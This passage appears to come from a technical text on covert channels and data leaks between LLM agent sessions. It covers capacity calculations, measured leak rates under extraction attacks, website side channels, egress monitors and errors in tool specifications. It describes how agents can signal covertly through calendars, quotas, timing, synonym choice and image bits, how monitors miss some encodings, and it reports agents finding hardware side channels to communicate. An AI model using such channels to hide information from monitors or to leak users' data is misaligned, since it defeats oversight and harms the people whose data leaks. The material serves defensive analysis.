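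Sometimes an agent's sources are harmless individually but harmful in combination. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report.

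Qiao and colleagues define this kind of leak as a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but two or more results together do. Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 such cases. Each case gives the agent six tools, and its task requires two to five of them. Every result the agent needs contains both information for the task and a fragment of the sensitive conclusion, so the agent can't avoid the fragments by making fewer calls.

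Six models completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Prompts that asked for more care helped only slightly. The cases are artificial, and the agents received prepared results instead of using live tools. The figures therefore don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they suggest current models rarely hold back such conclusions on their own.

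Labels on individual values can't express this risk. If all four results are open to the manager, anything based on them is open too, because the join of a label with itself is the same label. ChainCaps has the same limit, since the intersection of identical budgets is that budget. A join can be more restrictive than both of the labels it combines only if those labels differ.

The company could mark the search history as private from the start. That would protect the user's plans, but after reading the history the agent could no longer send the manager any expense report. A more precise policy would restrict only certain combinations of data. Costa and colleagues note that a monitor could keep a labelled record of a run and check rules about the whole record. Such a rule could stop the agent from sending the report once its context contained both the contact card and the search.

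Someone would first have to realise that this combination was sensitive. Four results can form 11 combinations of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million.

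## Measuring a channel and deciding what to do about it

Sorting the office matrix left two potential channels, and paired runs can confirm that a personnel record affects what Support receives. The company then has to close each channel, slow it down or accept it. The choice depends on how much information the channel can carry and how much harm leaking the secret would do.

### Capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For something that happens with probability p, the entropy is:

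```
h(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Let X be what the sender does and Y what the receiver observes. The information that gets through is the uncertainty about Y, minus the part that comes from noise:

```
I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)
```

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The capacity is the largest I(X;Y) the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each signal.

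Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* applied this to shared computers. A trial ends each time the receiver gets an output. The channel's input is everything the sender did during the trial, and other users' actions contribute to the noise. Millen proved that no information gets through if the sender is noninterfering with the receiver and acts independently of the other users.

A system can fail the noninterference test even when the receiver learns nothing about the sender. In Millen's example, a machine has two states, and any input from any user flips it. The machine fails the test because deleting the sender's input changes what the receiver sees. But if a third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, the receiver learns nothing about the sender. If the number is even with probability q, the capacity is 1 − h(q) bits per trial, or about 0.53 bits when q is 0.9.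 The capacity returns to a full bit if the receiver knows what the third user did. An analyst who relies on noise is therefore assuming that the receiver can neither observe nor control it.

### The office calendar

Suppose the calendar has 40 hourly slots a week and only Personnel books them. Each slot can carry one bit, so the calendar can carry at most 40 bits a week.

Now suppose that other staff book each slot Personnel leaves free with probability 0.1. If Support finds a slot free, Personnel certainly left it free. If the slot is taken, Support can't be sure who took it. Engineers call this a Z-channel, after the shape of a diagram of its possible outcomes. If Personnel leaves a fraction a of the slots free, each slot carries:

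```
I = h(0.9a) − a × h(0.1)
```

This is largest when Personnel leaves about 46% of the slots free. The capacity has a general formula, where p is the probability that somebody else books a free slot:

```
C = log2(1 + (1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p)))
  = log2(1 + 0.9 × 0.1^(1/9))
  ≈ 0.763 bits per slot
```

For 40 slots, that comes to 30.5 bits. If the calendar showed who booked each slot, the total would return to 40 bits, because a booking by somebody else would also show that Personnel had left the slot free.

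A salary band with eight equally likely values takes three bits, or about four slots at this capacity. Reaching capacity requires elaborate codes over many slots, but a simpler code also works. If Personnel uses three slots for each bit, a "free" signal fails only when other people book all three, which has a probability of 0.001. The band then takes nine slots and arrives correctly at least 99.7% of the time. A 256-bit encryption key would take more than eight weeks of the calendar even at full capacity.

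### From bits per slot to bits per second

Signals often take different amounts of time, so dividing the capacity by an average time can give the wrong rate. The National Computer Security Center recommended a method by Millen that counts how many different messages can be sent in a given time.

Suppose each tool call takes two seconds. A free slot then takes two seconds, for Support's check, and a booked slot takes four. Every message starts with one or the other, so without noise the number of messages that last t seconds is:

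```
N(t) = N(t − 2) + N(t − 4)
```

For large t, N(t) grows like x^t, where x^(−2) + x^(−4) = 1. This gives x ≈ 1.272, so the rate is log2(x) ≈ 0.35 bits per second. Other people's bookings reduce the rate to about 0.26 bits per second.

A real channel may also need time to reset, depending on the previous signal. The Center worked out two such cases for Secure Xenix. A channel that works by filling the table of file records could carry 47.6 bits per second. One that depends on whether a directory is empty could carry only 0.5, mainly because a failed attempt to remove a directory took three seconds. Both figures deliberately assume the worst case, in which no other program is running and the two sides need no time to synchronize, because the load on a computer varies and the analyst can't predict how the two sides will coordinate.

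The office calendar runs out after about two minutes of signalling, and the next grid arrives a week later. Its rate averaged over the week is only 0.00005 bits per second. The Center noted that rates normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely, but advised analysts to examine a temporary channel if it could leak a lot of data. For a temporary channel, the analyst should report the total bits leaked as well as the rate.

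### The American thresholds

In 1985, the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for rating secure computers. The standard included advice on covert channels, which the Center explained in 1993:

| Greatest rate, in bits per second | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Ignore the channel |
| 0.1 to 1 | Remove it if possible, otherwise audit its use |
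| Above 1 | Remove it or reduce it to 1 if possible, and audit any use that remains |
| Above 100 | Such a channel seems inappropriate in a secure system |

The limit of 100 bits per second came from old computer terminals, which ran at about that speed. A covert channel that fast could leak data as quickly as the computer normally displayed it. The lower limits were a compromise, since closing channels can slow a system down and most sites could accept a channel of 1 bit per second.

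The Center admitted that no specific policy justified the values of 0.1 and 1. It argued that the right limit depends on where a system is used, so designers cannot set it in advance. It therefore recommended delays that an administrator can adjust.

### Why short secrets need another measure

A channel that runs at 0.1 bits per second can carry 8,640 bits a day. At that rate, sending a one-megabyte file would take about two and a half years, but a 256-bit key would take 43 minutes and the salary band 30 seconds, so the limit usefully protects only the file. Averaged over a week, the calendar channel is about 2,000 times slower, yet it can reveal the salary band in a single morning and afternoon.

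For a short secret, it is more useful to ask how likely the receiver is to guess it. Before receiving a signal, the best guess is the most likely value. Afterwards, it is the most likely value given what the receiver observed:

```
Before:  V = max over x of p(x)
After:   V' = sum over y of [max over x of p(x) p(y|x)]
```

If a salary falls in one of eight equally likely bands, the receiver has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the band. One reliable bit raises that chance to 1 in 4, and three bits identify the band. Leaking three bits of a random 256-bit key is harmless because 2²⁵³ possible keys remain.

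The average amount of information leaked can hide this difference even for a single secret. Suppose one faulty tool always reveals the first 32 bits of the key, and another reveals the whole key in one run out of eight and nothing in the others. Both leak 32 bits on average. But after one run, the receiver has almost no chance of guessing the full key from the first tool's output, and a 12.5% chance of having received it from the second.

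Average measures can make the leak of a rare secret look small. Suppose 1% of employees face dismissal. Whether a particular employee is one of them has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a channel that reveals the answer perfectly leaks only 0.08 bits on average. The chance of guessing correctly also barely changes, from 99% to 100%, because "no dismissal" was already a good guess. The employee cares how much a particular observation reveals, so this needs to be checked too.

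Suppose Personnel always books a certain slot before this dismissal, and other staff book it 10% of the time when no dismissal is coming. Finding the slot taken then raises the probability of dismissal from 1% to 9%. If Personnel books two such slots, finding both taken raises it to 50%, and with three slots it rises to 91%. The analyst should therefore calculate the receiver's belief after the most revealing observation, as well as the averages.

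### What a channel could carry and what an agent leaks

A channel's capacity is the most information a sender could convey by using it as well as possible. An agent doing ordinary work may reveal far less. In the earlier example, Personnel booked a slot in 60% of runs with a dismissal file and 50% of runs with a routine one. If both files are equally likely, the slot carries about 0.007 bits, and checking it improves Support's chance of guessing the file from 50% to 55%. If a script booked the slot for every dismissal file and never for a routine one, the slot would carry a full bit.

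*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for two paths through a tool. Private data could appear in the arguments of a tool call, or in a tool result that the agent repeated to the attacker. Both paths are overt because they carry text, but the experiment shows how far the two measurements can differ.

In the deterministic setting, fixed software took the place of the model's choices, and this confirmed that an attacker could recover the data from either path. The researchers then let five language models make the choices. They sent 30 requests designed to extract data and repeated the set with five random seeds. They also tested requests for similar work without the wording that asked for the data. The table gives the percentage of requests that leaked at least one private item:

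| Model | Attack, arguments | Attack, repeated result | Ordinary, arguments | Ordinary, repeated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 30.7 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek leaked nothing during ordinary work but leaked in every attack. A company that tested only ordinary requests would have considered it and Qwen3.5-plus the safest of the five. Each figure comes from 150 requests, so the zeros don't rule out rare leaks.

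The researchers counted a leak when the output contained an exact match for a private item. They then read 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed something useful to an attacker, including 12 with no exact match. An automatic count can therefore understate the leak rate.

The right measurement depends on the threat. If outsiders can put text into Personnel's context, the company should plan for the channel's capacity, because planted instructions could make Personnel send information deliberately. The company can rely on the ordinary leak rate only if it is confident that this won't happen, and a new model or prompt can change that rate.

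Liang and colleagues studied a case in between, where the agent did its normal work but a hostile website influenced its choices. In one experiment, the site tried to tell which of four references matched the agent's private task, using six kinds of signal:

| Signal | Wrong bits | Seconds per attempt | Rough rate, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent requested | 3.6% | 6.4 | 0.24 |
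| Whether it made a request | 6.2% | 12.6 | 0.10 |
| Number of requests | 16.8% | 15.8 | 0.04 |
| Order of requests | 20.4% | 14.2 | 0.04 |
| Amount of data transferred | 22.7% | 9.3 | 0.02 |
| Timing | 26.1% | 26.5 | 0.01 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, allowing for attempts that produced no signal and treating errors in different bits as independent. Timing was slow and unreliable, but the choice of page carried information at more than twice the rate that can be ignored under the American guidance. All these results come from one research task, so other tasks may give different rates.

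### Removing or dividing what is shared

The surest response is to stop sharing the resource. In the office, separate quotas of 50 gigabytes would close the quota channel but waste space, since Support may run out while Personnel has 30 gigabytes free. The Center warned that dividing memory can slow a system considerably for the same reason, but found that some things, such as the names programs use to contact each other, can be divided with little loss.

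Sessions can also take turns. The Center described a scheduler that lets programs run at the same time only if they have the same secrecy level, so that they can't signal by competing for the hardware. If every waiting program has a different level, all processors but one are idle.

For the calendar, the company could reserve ten fixed slots a week for Personnel and always show them to Support as taken. Support would learn nothing from them, because they would look the same whether or not Personnel used them. But the room would be empty whenever Personnel didn't need a reserved slot, and an eleventh meeting would require an exception that Support might notice.

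### Fixing the form and timing of messages

Support has to write to customers, so a company can't remove the channel between them, but it can reduce the number of ways Support's messages can vary.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which agents declare what they need for a task and get access to nothing else. They expect four kinds of channel to remain:

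- the time between calls;
- the size of an output;
- whether the agent makes a call at all;
- the choice among several acceptable wordings or orders.

The proposed system would send outside requests in batches at fixed times, pad outputs to fixed sizes, require templates for sensitive work, and limit how much an agent can send. These precautions are sensible, but the paper reports no measurements, so its claim that the remaining channels would be hard to exploit is untested.

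Each measure also still lets some information through. If the calendar published all new bookings at five o'clock, Support could no longer tell what time Personnel made each one, but it would still see which slots were taken. A template that offers eight standard replies still lets an agent send three bits by choosing one.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that rewrites, delays or blocks an agent's outgoing messages. Metere tested it with 15 programs that encode random secrets in text, images, sound or timing, each with a matching decoder, and measured the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered. Most of these programs hide data inside permitted messages, but the same method works for covert channels.

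The monitor's default setting makes only changes that readers wouldn't notice, such as deleting invisible characters. This completely blocked five of the text encodings but left four others, including the choice of synonyms, at full capacity, though the monitor flagged those four in every trial. With all its defences on, the monitor blocked every text encoding tested. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the information in the timing channel, while releasing messages at a constant pace left none.

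A measured capacity of zero shows only that the decoder being tested failed. The true capacity depends on the best possible code, so it could be higher. In Metere's image tests, a mild reduction in colour detail defeated a decoder that read the lowest bit of each colour value, but a decoder that read the next bit still recovered everything. The stronger default reduction defeated both, though Metere acknowledges that an attacker could use the next bit up.

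The text tests used only 20 trials per encoding, and Metere wrote both the monitor and the attacks. Metere did not measure the effect of having a language model rephrase each message. Rephrasing could remove unusual wording, but it adds cost, and the model might follow instructions hidden in the text. Differences in overall brightness between images could still carry up to three bits per image in the default setting. Pacing messages makes an interactive agent slower to respond.

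### Adding noise and delays

Adding noise to a value does little harm when nobody needs it to be exact. The Center's example is process numbers, which are often assigned in order, like the ticket numbers described earlier, and can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning them at random can make the rate negligible and hardly affects performance. The same change would suit a ticket system. Randomizing the clocks that programs can read slowed one VAX computer by only 5% to 6%.

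In the office calendar, noise means false bookings, and each one takes a room away from somebody who may need it:

| Chance that a free slot gets another booking | Bits per slot | Bits per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.763 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 12.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 2.2 |

Even with nine out of ten free slots blocked, the calendar could carry most of the information in a salary band each week. The false bookings are also useless as noise if support can recognise them.

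Delays work best when they affect only rare events. The Center therefore recommended delaying the error a program gets when a resource runs out, which seldom happens in normal use. But a sender can adapt by causing the error less often. Suppose Personnel and Support share a rate limit, and Support gets either an answer in two seconds or an error that the company has delayed to 22 seconds. If both were equally common, each bit would take 12 seconds on average, for a rate of 0.08 bits per second. A sender who causes the error only about one time in six can reach 0.12 bits per second, which is above the threshold of 0.1. The Center preferred the counting method to a simple average because it gives this higher figure.

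Metere's monitor instead limits the total number of bits that messages could hide. It estimates this number for each message and subtracts it from a budget for that destination, which refills at a fixed rate. The estimates are deliberately high, so a harmless encoded attachment can use up the budget and delay later messages. The budget can't go below one bit, because an agent can always signal by sending a message or staying silent, and one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no secret such as whether someone will be dismissed.

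### Auditing

If the company leaves a channel open, it can log the channel's use and investigate. The Center treated auditing mainly as a deterrent, and the 1985 standard required a system to be able to audit its known storage channels but didn't require anyone to audit them. Deterrence is likely to be weaker with agents, because a stranger who plants instructions in a job application has less to fear from the company's logs than an employee does.

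Detection is difficult too. The Center found that ordinary logs often can't distinguish covert signalling from normal use, or the sender from the receiver, because one operation may both change and read an attribute. For example, an entry for `upload_attachment` doesn't show whether Support was saving a customer's file or testing the quota. The log would need to include how much storage was in use before and after each call. Even then, the log might not reveal what leaked, since the sender can encrypt the message first.

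## What a clean result shows when tools are incompletely specified

A company can measure and close only the channels its analyst has found. If the analysis finds none, how far the company can trust that result depends mainly on the tool specifications.

The shared resource matrix, the search through states and the label monitor all give a guarantee of the same form: no forbidden flow exists, provided that the specifications include every real reference and modification. For the matrix, the proof is short. The closure rule never produces fewer references when it starts from more entries, so a recorded matrix that contains every true entry has a closure that contains every true flow:

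```
If    true entries          ⊆  recorded entries
then  closure(true entries) ⊆  closure(recorded entries)
```

If the recorded closure contains no forbidden flow, the true closure can't contain any either, as long as no entry is missing from the record. Extra entries don't affect this argument.

Paired runs and germline execution don't depend on tool specifications, though each has limits of its own.

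### One entry too few and one too many

Suppose the analyst relied on the description of `upload_attachment` and left out the R for Q, the amount of storage used. The closed office matrix still contains an alarm because Support can check the room. The company responds by withdrawing `check_room`, and the analyst recomputes the closure. The `send_email` column then grows as follows:

| Pass | New R with the correct matrix | New R without the entry for Q |
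|---|---|---|
| Start | C | C |
| 1 | Q | None |
| 2 | H | |
| 3 | P, S | |
| 4 | None | |

If the entry is missing, the calculation stops after one pass and the result is clean. The company would conclude it had solved the problem, although Personnel could still signal to Support by filling the storage.

Without `check_room`, the correct matrix has 17 entries. Deleting any one of four entries makes the result clean: the R for H or the M for Q in `save_note`, or the R for Q or the M for C in `upload_attachment`. Deleting any one of the other 13 leaves at least one forbidden flow in the results. A matrix that is 94% complete can therefore hide the only remaining channel or be just as useful as a complete one, depending on which entry is missing.

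A superfluous entry does less harm. Suppose the company has also given each session its own quota, so no forbidden flow remains. The analyst marks an R for the room slot in `upload_attachment` because the tool's description doesn't cover failures. The closure now shows a route from the personnel file through the booking to Support's context. The analyst books the room in a test system, repeats the upload and gets the same response as before. After also checking the code, the analyst can delete the entry.

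### The worst case for an unknown tool

Suppose Support gets a translation tool from a server whose code nobody at the company can inspect. The guarantee requires a record that includes every true entry, and any cell could contain one, so the only safe record has both an R and an M in every row. This extends Kemmerer's rule for undefined results, which covers only the R.

With one such tool, the closure puts an R in every cell, even after the company separates the quotas and withdraws `check_room`. The translation tool would also break the policy by itself, since it might read the file and write to the outside mailbox in one call.

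The cost is easiest to see by counting the pairs of tools that a session may combine. Suppose a company has 20 tools. Five read private data, five send data out, and ten do neither. A session may not have a tool that reads private data together with one that sends data out. There are 190 pairs, and this rule forbids 25 of them. If the company knows nothing about five of the ten harmless tools, it has to exclude them from every session:

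| What the company knows about the five tools | Usable pairs |
|---|---|
| They neither read private data nor send data out | 165 |
| Nothing | 80 |
| They can't send data out | 140 |

The last row shows the value of partial knowledge. The five tools might still read private data, so no session may combine them with a tool that sends data out, but all their other pairings are usable. The company can get this knowledge without the developer's cooperation. If it runs a tool without network access, and the restriction works, it can leave the tool's M entries for outside attributes empty. Similarly, if the translation tool runs in a process that has its own storage and receives only the text to translate, it needs entries only for Support's context.

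Software doesn't always follow the worst-case rule. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, tested OpenAPPA, an open-source monitor that tracks who may read the data an agent has received. If a tool's entry doesn't name an audience, OpenAPPA treats its data as unrestricted. An entry with no audience is valid for a tool that reads public web pages, but someone who forgets to label a salary database creates the same entry. OpenAPPA rejects some malformed labels when it loads a policy, but it can't tell whether a well-formed label suits the tool.

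### How often specifications leave a hole

Karunanithi tested how well language models write the specifications, using 114 tools from the MCP servers of GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. The rules that OpenAPPA's developers had already written for these tools served as the correct answers. Under those rules, 93 of the tools return restricted data, meant only for the user or for people in the organisation.

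Fifteen models acted as authors. Twelve were small models run locally, and three were newer commercial models from Anthropic. Each model received one tool at a time, with its name and the first sentence of its description, and chose where the tool's output could go from among the user's screen, internal email, a temporary file or any network address. The models did this once without further guidance and once with a written policy that gave the rule for each type of data.

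Each model's answers then formed a catalogue of specifications for all 114 tools. Karunanithi loaded the catalogues into OpenAPPA and ChainCaps, which attaches a list of permitted destinations to each value. Karunanithi then tried to send the output of every restricted tool to an attacker's web address, sometimes through one or two tools that only reformat data. A catalogue counted as open if at least one attempt succeeded.

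| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools wrongly allowed to use any network address | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Attacks blocked, on average | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Open catalogues | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

An attacker needs only one route, so blocking 89% of attacks is not enough. One of the commercial models made a single mistake with the policy, and its catalogue was still open even though it blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

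The written policy reduced the share of restricted tools with any excess permission from 67% to 21%, but the most dangerous permission became slightly more common. Two of the small models made 155 of the 175 network mistakes, while the three commercial models made one such mistake in 279 decisions. Most of the authors were small models, so 9 of 15 isn't an estimate of the share of companies with an open catalogue. The study tested only direct transfers of data and excluded covert channels.

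Karunanithi also generated artificial catalogues in which 30% of the tools returned confidential data, and each of those tools had an 8% chance of being wrongly specified. The share of attacks blocked stayed at about 92% at every catalogue size. The share of open catalogues rose from 22% with 10 tools to 71% with 50 and 99% with 200. As Karunanithi acknowledges, this follows from the chosen error rate. The simulation did test whether passing data through several tools would remove some of the false permissions, and none were removed. ChainCaps and OpenAPPA made the same decision on all 488,400 paths that both received.

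When the wrong permissions included email and files, a test that tried only web addresses missed many of them. With errors distributed as in one set of model answers, it found 30% of 200-tool catalogues open, while a test that also tried email and files found 99% open. Similarly, an analyst who looks for signals only in Support's emails could miss one in the storage quota.

### Why shared errors change the estimate

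If M decisions are independent and each is wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

```
P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^M
```

With an error rate of 1%, the probability that all decisions are correct is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, for five decisions and 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, for 60. For a 95% chance of no error in 60 decisions, the error rate would have to be below 0.09%.

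But one author's decisions are rarely independent of each other. If 100 authors each specify 60 tools, and 92 of them make no mistakes while the other 8 get every tool wrong, the average error rate is 8%, and 8% of the catalogues are open. If all 100 authors instead get a random 8% of their tools wrong, more than 99% of the catalogues are open. The share of attacks blocked is 92% in both cases.

The models that wrote the specifications fell between these extremes. In a separate trial, they specified 19 tools that read sensitive data. With a written policy, a model gave excess permissions to anywhere from 0 to 17 of them. These counts varied about nine times as much as they would have if the decisions had been independent.

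Karunanithi described this with an author-effect model. Each author has a personal error rate π, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The author then makes mistakes independently at that rate. For a catalogue with S sensitive tools, the chance of at least one hole is:

```
P(open) = 1 − average over authors of (1 − π)^S
```

The more the authors differ, the further this falls below the estimate for independent errors. The next table gives the results for catalogues of 200 tools, 60 of them sensitive, at an average error rate of 8%. The last column gives the number of independent decisions that would produce each risk.

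| Relation between errors | Open catalogues | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.4% | 60 |
| As in the trial without the policy | 50.5% | 8.2 |
| As in the trial with the policy | 35.0% | 5.2 |
| One decision for all tools | 8.0% | 1 |

A catalogue by one of these authors therefore behaved as if it rested on about five independent decisions instead of 60 (95% interval 3.4 to 9.2). This makes a catalogue less likely to have any holes, but the holes that occur are larger. In the simulation based on the trial with the policy, an open catalogue had an average of 13.7 wrongly specified tools, compared with 4.8 under independence.

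The model also fitted the real catalogues well. It predicted that 62% would be open without the policy and 31% with it, and the actual shares were 60% and 40%. Under independence, almost every catalogue would have been open. However, Karunanithi fitted the model to the same answers it was predicting, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than its accuracy for new authors.

The figure of five shouldn't be applied to a shared resource matrix. In Karunanithi's test, each wrong specification opened a path by itself, but in the office's matrix, leaving out a single entry could hide the quota channel for only 4 of the 17 entries. Different people may also make the same errors in a matrix. No description mentions the quota, so anyone working from the descriptions will probably miss it, and asking a second model to check the first would not help. A second source of evidence, such as the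 code or a test with full storage, is more likely to have different gaps.

A company can estimate its own error rate by having several people or models specify the same tools separately, then checking a sample of the specifications against the tools' behaviour. Giving one model each tool in a separate request isn't enough, because Karunanithi did this and the errors still clustered.

### Putting a bound on the probability of a leak

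Some uncertainty remains even with careful work. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that takes this uncertainty into account by computing an upper bound on the probability that an agent's next action breaks the policy. The monitor blocks the action if the bound is too high.

In their example, an agent removes sensitive details from file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. Three probabilities go into the calculation:

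- File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9.
- File B contains sensitive data with probability 0.2.
- The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

The email leaks something if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. If the three facts were independent, the first would happen with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total would be:

```
0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272
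```

But the tool might fail specifically on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, every failure happens when A is sensitive and B is not. The first probability is then 0.1 and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, it will allow this email if it assumes independence and block it if it assumes the worst case.

Computing the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, more than a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only each fact and each pair of facts, or 496 numbers for 30 facts. They prove that it never underestimates the exact worst case. On recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, the approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and caught every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. Sampling that assumed independence caught between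 60% and 92% of those actions. At least 98% of the actions the approximation blocked were over the limit.

These tests show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't show that it prevents leaks in practice. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random and used the same probabilities to determine which actions should be blocked. A company would have to measure these probabilities. For example, it could run a redaction tool on documents with known contents and calculate an upper confidence limit for the tool's failure rate.

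A rate measured this way applies only to similar documents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume, without testing it, that attackers can't influence how often a tool fails, either because the tool receives only trusted input or because it resists manipulation. In the example, if an attacker can phrase text so that the redaction always fails, the worst-case risk rises from 30% to 100%, but the monitor still calculates 30%. Agents are especially exposed because a stranger's email could instruct Personnel to describe a dismissal in words that a detector doesn't recognise.

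The method doesn't cover missing matrix entries either. It needs rules for how each tool passes on sensitive data, and the researchers wrote some of these by hand for commands with unclear effects. If the rules for `upload_attachment` leave out the quota, the calculated probability doesn't account for that route. The researchers suggest that future work include uncertainty about the rules themselves.

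Such an extension would give a useful bound only if the matrix entries were very reliable or there were evidence about how their errors are related. Suppose a clean result depends on 60 entries, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1% if all the errors come from one shared mistake, and 45% if they are independent. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the worst case is 60 × 1% = 60%, and with 100 entries it reaches 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report the same effect for long runs, where the bound can approach 100% even when each probability is small.

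### Tools that change after the analysis

A correct specification can become wrong within a month if the tools change. When Karunanithi matched OpenAPPA's rules to the code of the four servers, one rule covered a GitHub tool that the server no longer defined. A leftover rule does no harm, but a missing rule for a new tool can. Karunanithi also excluded two Sentry tools that list or call other tools. The specification entries for such a tool depend on what it can call at the time.

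A change to a tool's output can matter even if its name, description and arguments stay the same. If the storage service changes its success message from "saved" to "saved, 31.4 GB free", the matrix stays the same, because `upload_attachment` already has an R for Q. But Support no longer has to wait for the storage to fill up. With a limit of 100 gigabytes, the new message can take about a thousand values, so a single upload could reveal up to ten bits instead of one. The matrix does change if `send_email` starts to report that a recipient's mailbox is full, because the tool then needs a new R for the outside mailbox and a new M for Support's context.

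The company can record the exact code version of each tool on its own machines and refuse to run any other version until someone has checked it. This doesn't work for a remote service, which can change without notice. For those, the company can save the calls from its original tests, repeat them on a schedule, and compare the full text of the results. This would catch the new storage message but miss a change that appears only in a state the tests don't reach.

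### When the implementation loses a property of the specification

Even a complete and current specification may not be enough, because a program can follow it exactly and still leak information. This is called the refinement problem, and it arises when the specification leaves a choice open and the programmer makes it.

Suppose a search tool is specified to return all matching documents in any order. Personnel has just opened one of three documents that match Support's search. The specification allows the same six orders whichever document Personnel opened, so an analyst who compares the results Support could receive in each case finds no difference. The programmer then adds a cache that makes the tool return the most recently opened document first. Each result is still one of the six permitted orders, but Support can now tell which document Personnel opened.

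If every run that a specification allows obeys a rule such as "never email a customer the word 'redundancy'", so does every run of a program that follows the specification. Noninterference can hold for the specification and still fail for the program, because it compares runs with different secrets, and the program can make those runs differ by choosing among permitted results based on the secret.

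Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, can have a similar effect. Solko-Breslin and colleagues include six test cases based on cryptographic programs in which the compiler may place sensitive intermediate results in the same register or memory location. A reviewer who read only the source code would miss this leak, because the source code doesn't specify which registers the program uses.

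The worst-case rule for unknown tools therefore also applies to any choice the specification leaves open, so the analyst marks an R in every row that could influence that choice. The developer can remove these entries by fixing the choice in the specification, for example by requiring alphabetical order, and testing that the program complies.

### Channels below the tools

The office matrix describes what tools do through their arguments, results and intended side effects. The tools run on processors, memory and networks, which the matrix doesn't include.

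Cloud services can be less isolated than their documentation suggests. BeyondTrust (2026) found that data could leave a mode of Amazon Web Services' code interpreter that Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. Amazon first corrected the documentation and later closed the route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had told agents to attack its own research environments, and that they had found hardware side channels through which agents could communicate.

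The analyst can include the hardware by adding a row for each shared machine. Every tool on that machine uses the processor and may detect when others use it, so each gets an R and an M. If tools from both office sessions run on the same machine, the closure gives each of them a reference to the personnel file. This is correct as a worst case, but it hides all the other differences between the tools.

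A separate analysis for this level is usually more practical. The company can run each domain's tools on separate machines, or measure how fast the shared hardware can carry a signal and decide whether to accept that rate. If it does neither, its result applies only to channels through the tools' normal interfaces.

### What to report

Karunanithi recommends that evaluations of tool specifications report the share of catalogues with at least one hole, the kinds of destination the tests tried, and the effective number of independent decisions. An analysis of covert channels needs more, because another person should be able to tell which assumptions its result depends on. The report should include:

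- **Policy:** the domains, the outside observers and the forbidden directions of flow.
- **Versions:** the tools, servers and models covered, with the date and the changes that would require a new analysis.
- **Entries:** the evidence for each R and M, the number of entries that rest only on a description, and the reason for leaving doubtful cells empty.
- **Authors:** who filled in the matrix, whether anyone did it independently, and how often they disagreed.
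- **Tests:** the starting states and call sequences, the number of runs, and the smallest difference they could reliably detect.
- **Probabilities:** where any error rates came from and whether an outsider could influence them.
- **Limits:** the level at which the model stops, and any shared hardware or services below it.
- **Open channels:** the capacity of each, what secrets it could reveal, and who decided to accept it.

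For the office with separate quotas and no `check_room`, the main statement could read: "We found no route from the personnel file to Support or the outside mailbox through the seven attributes listed. This result covers the five tools in the versions tested on 1 October. Two entries for the storage service are based on its documentation. We did not examine response times, and both sessions run on the same machine."
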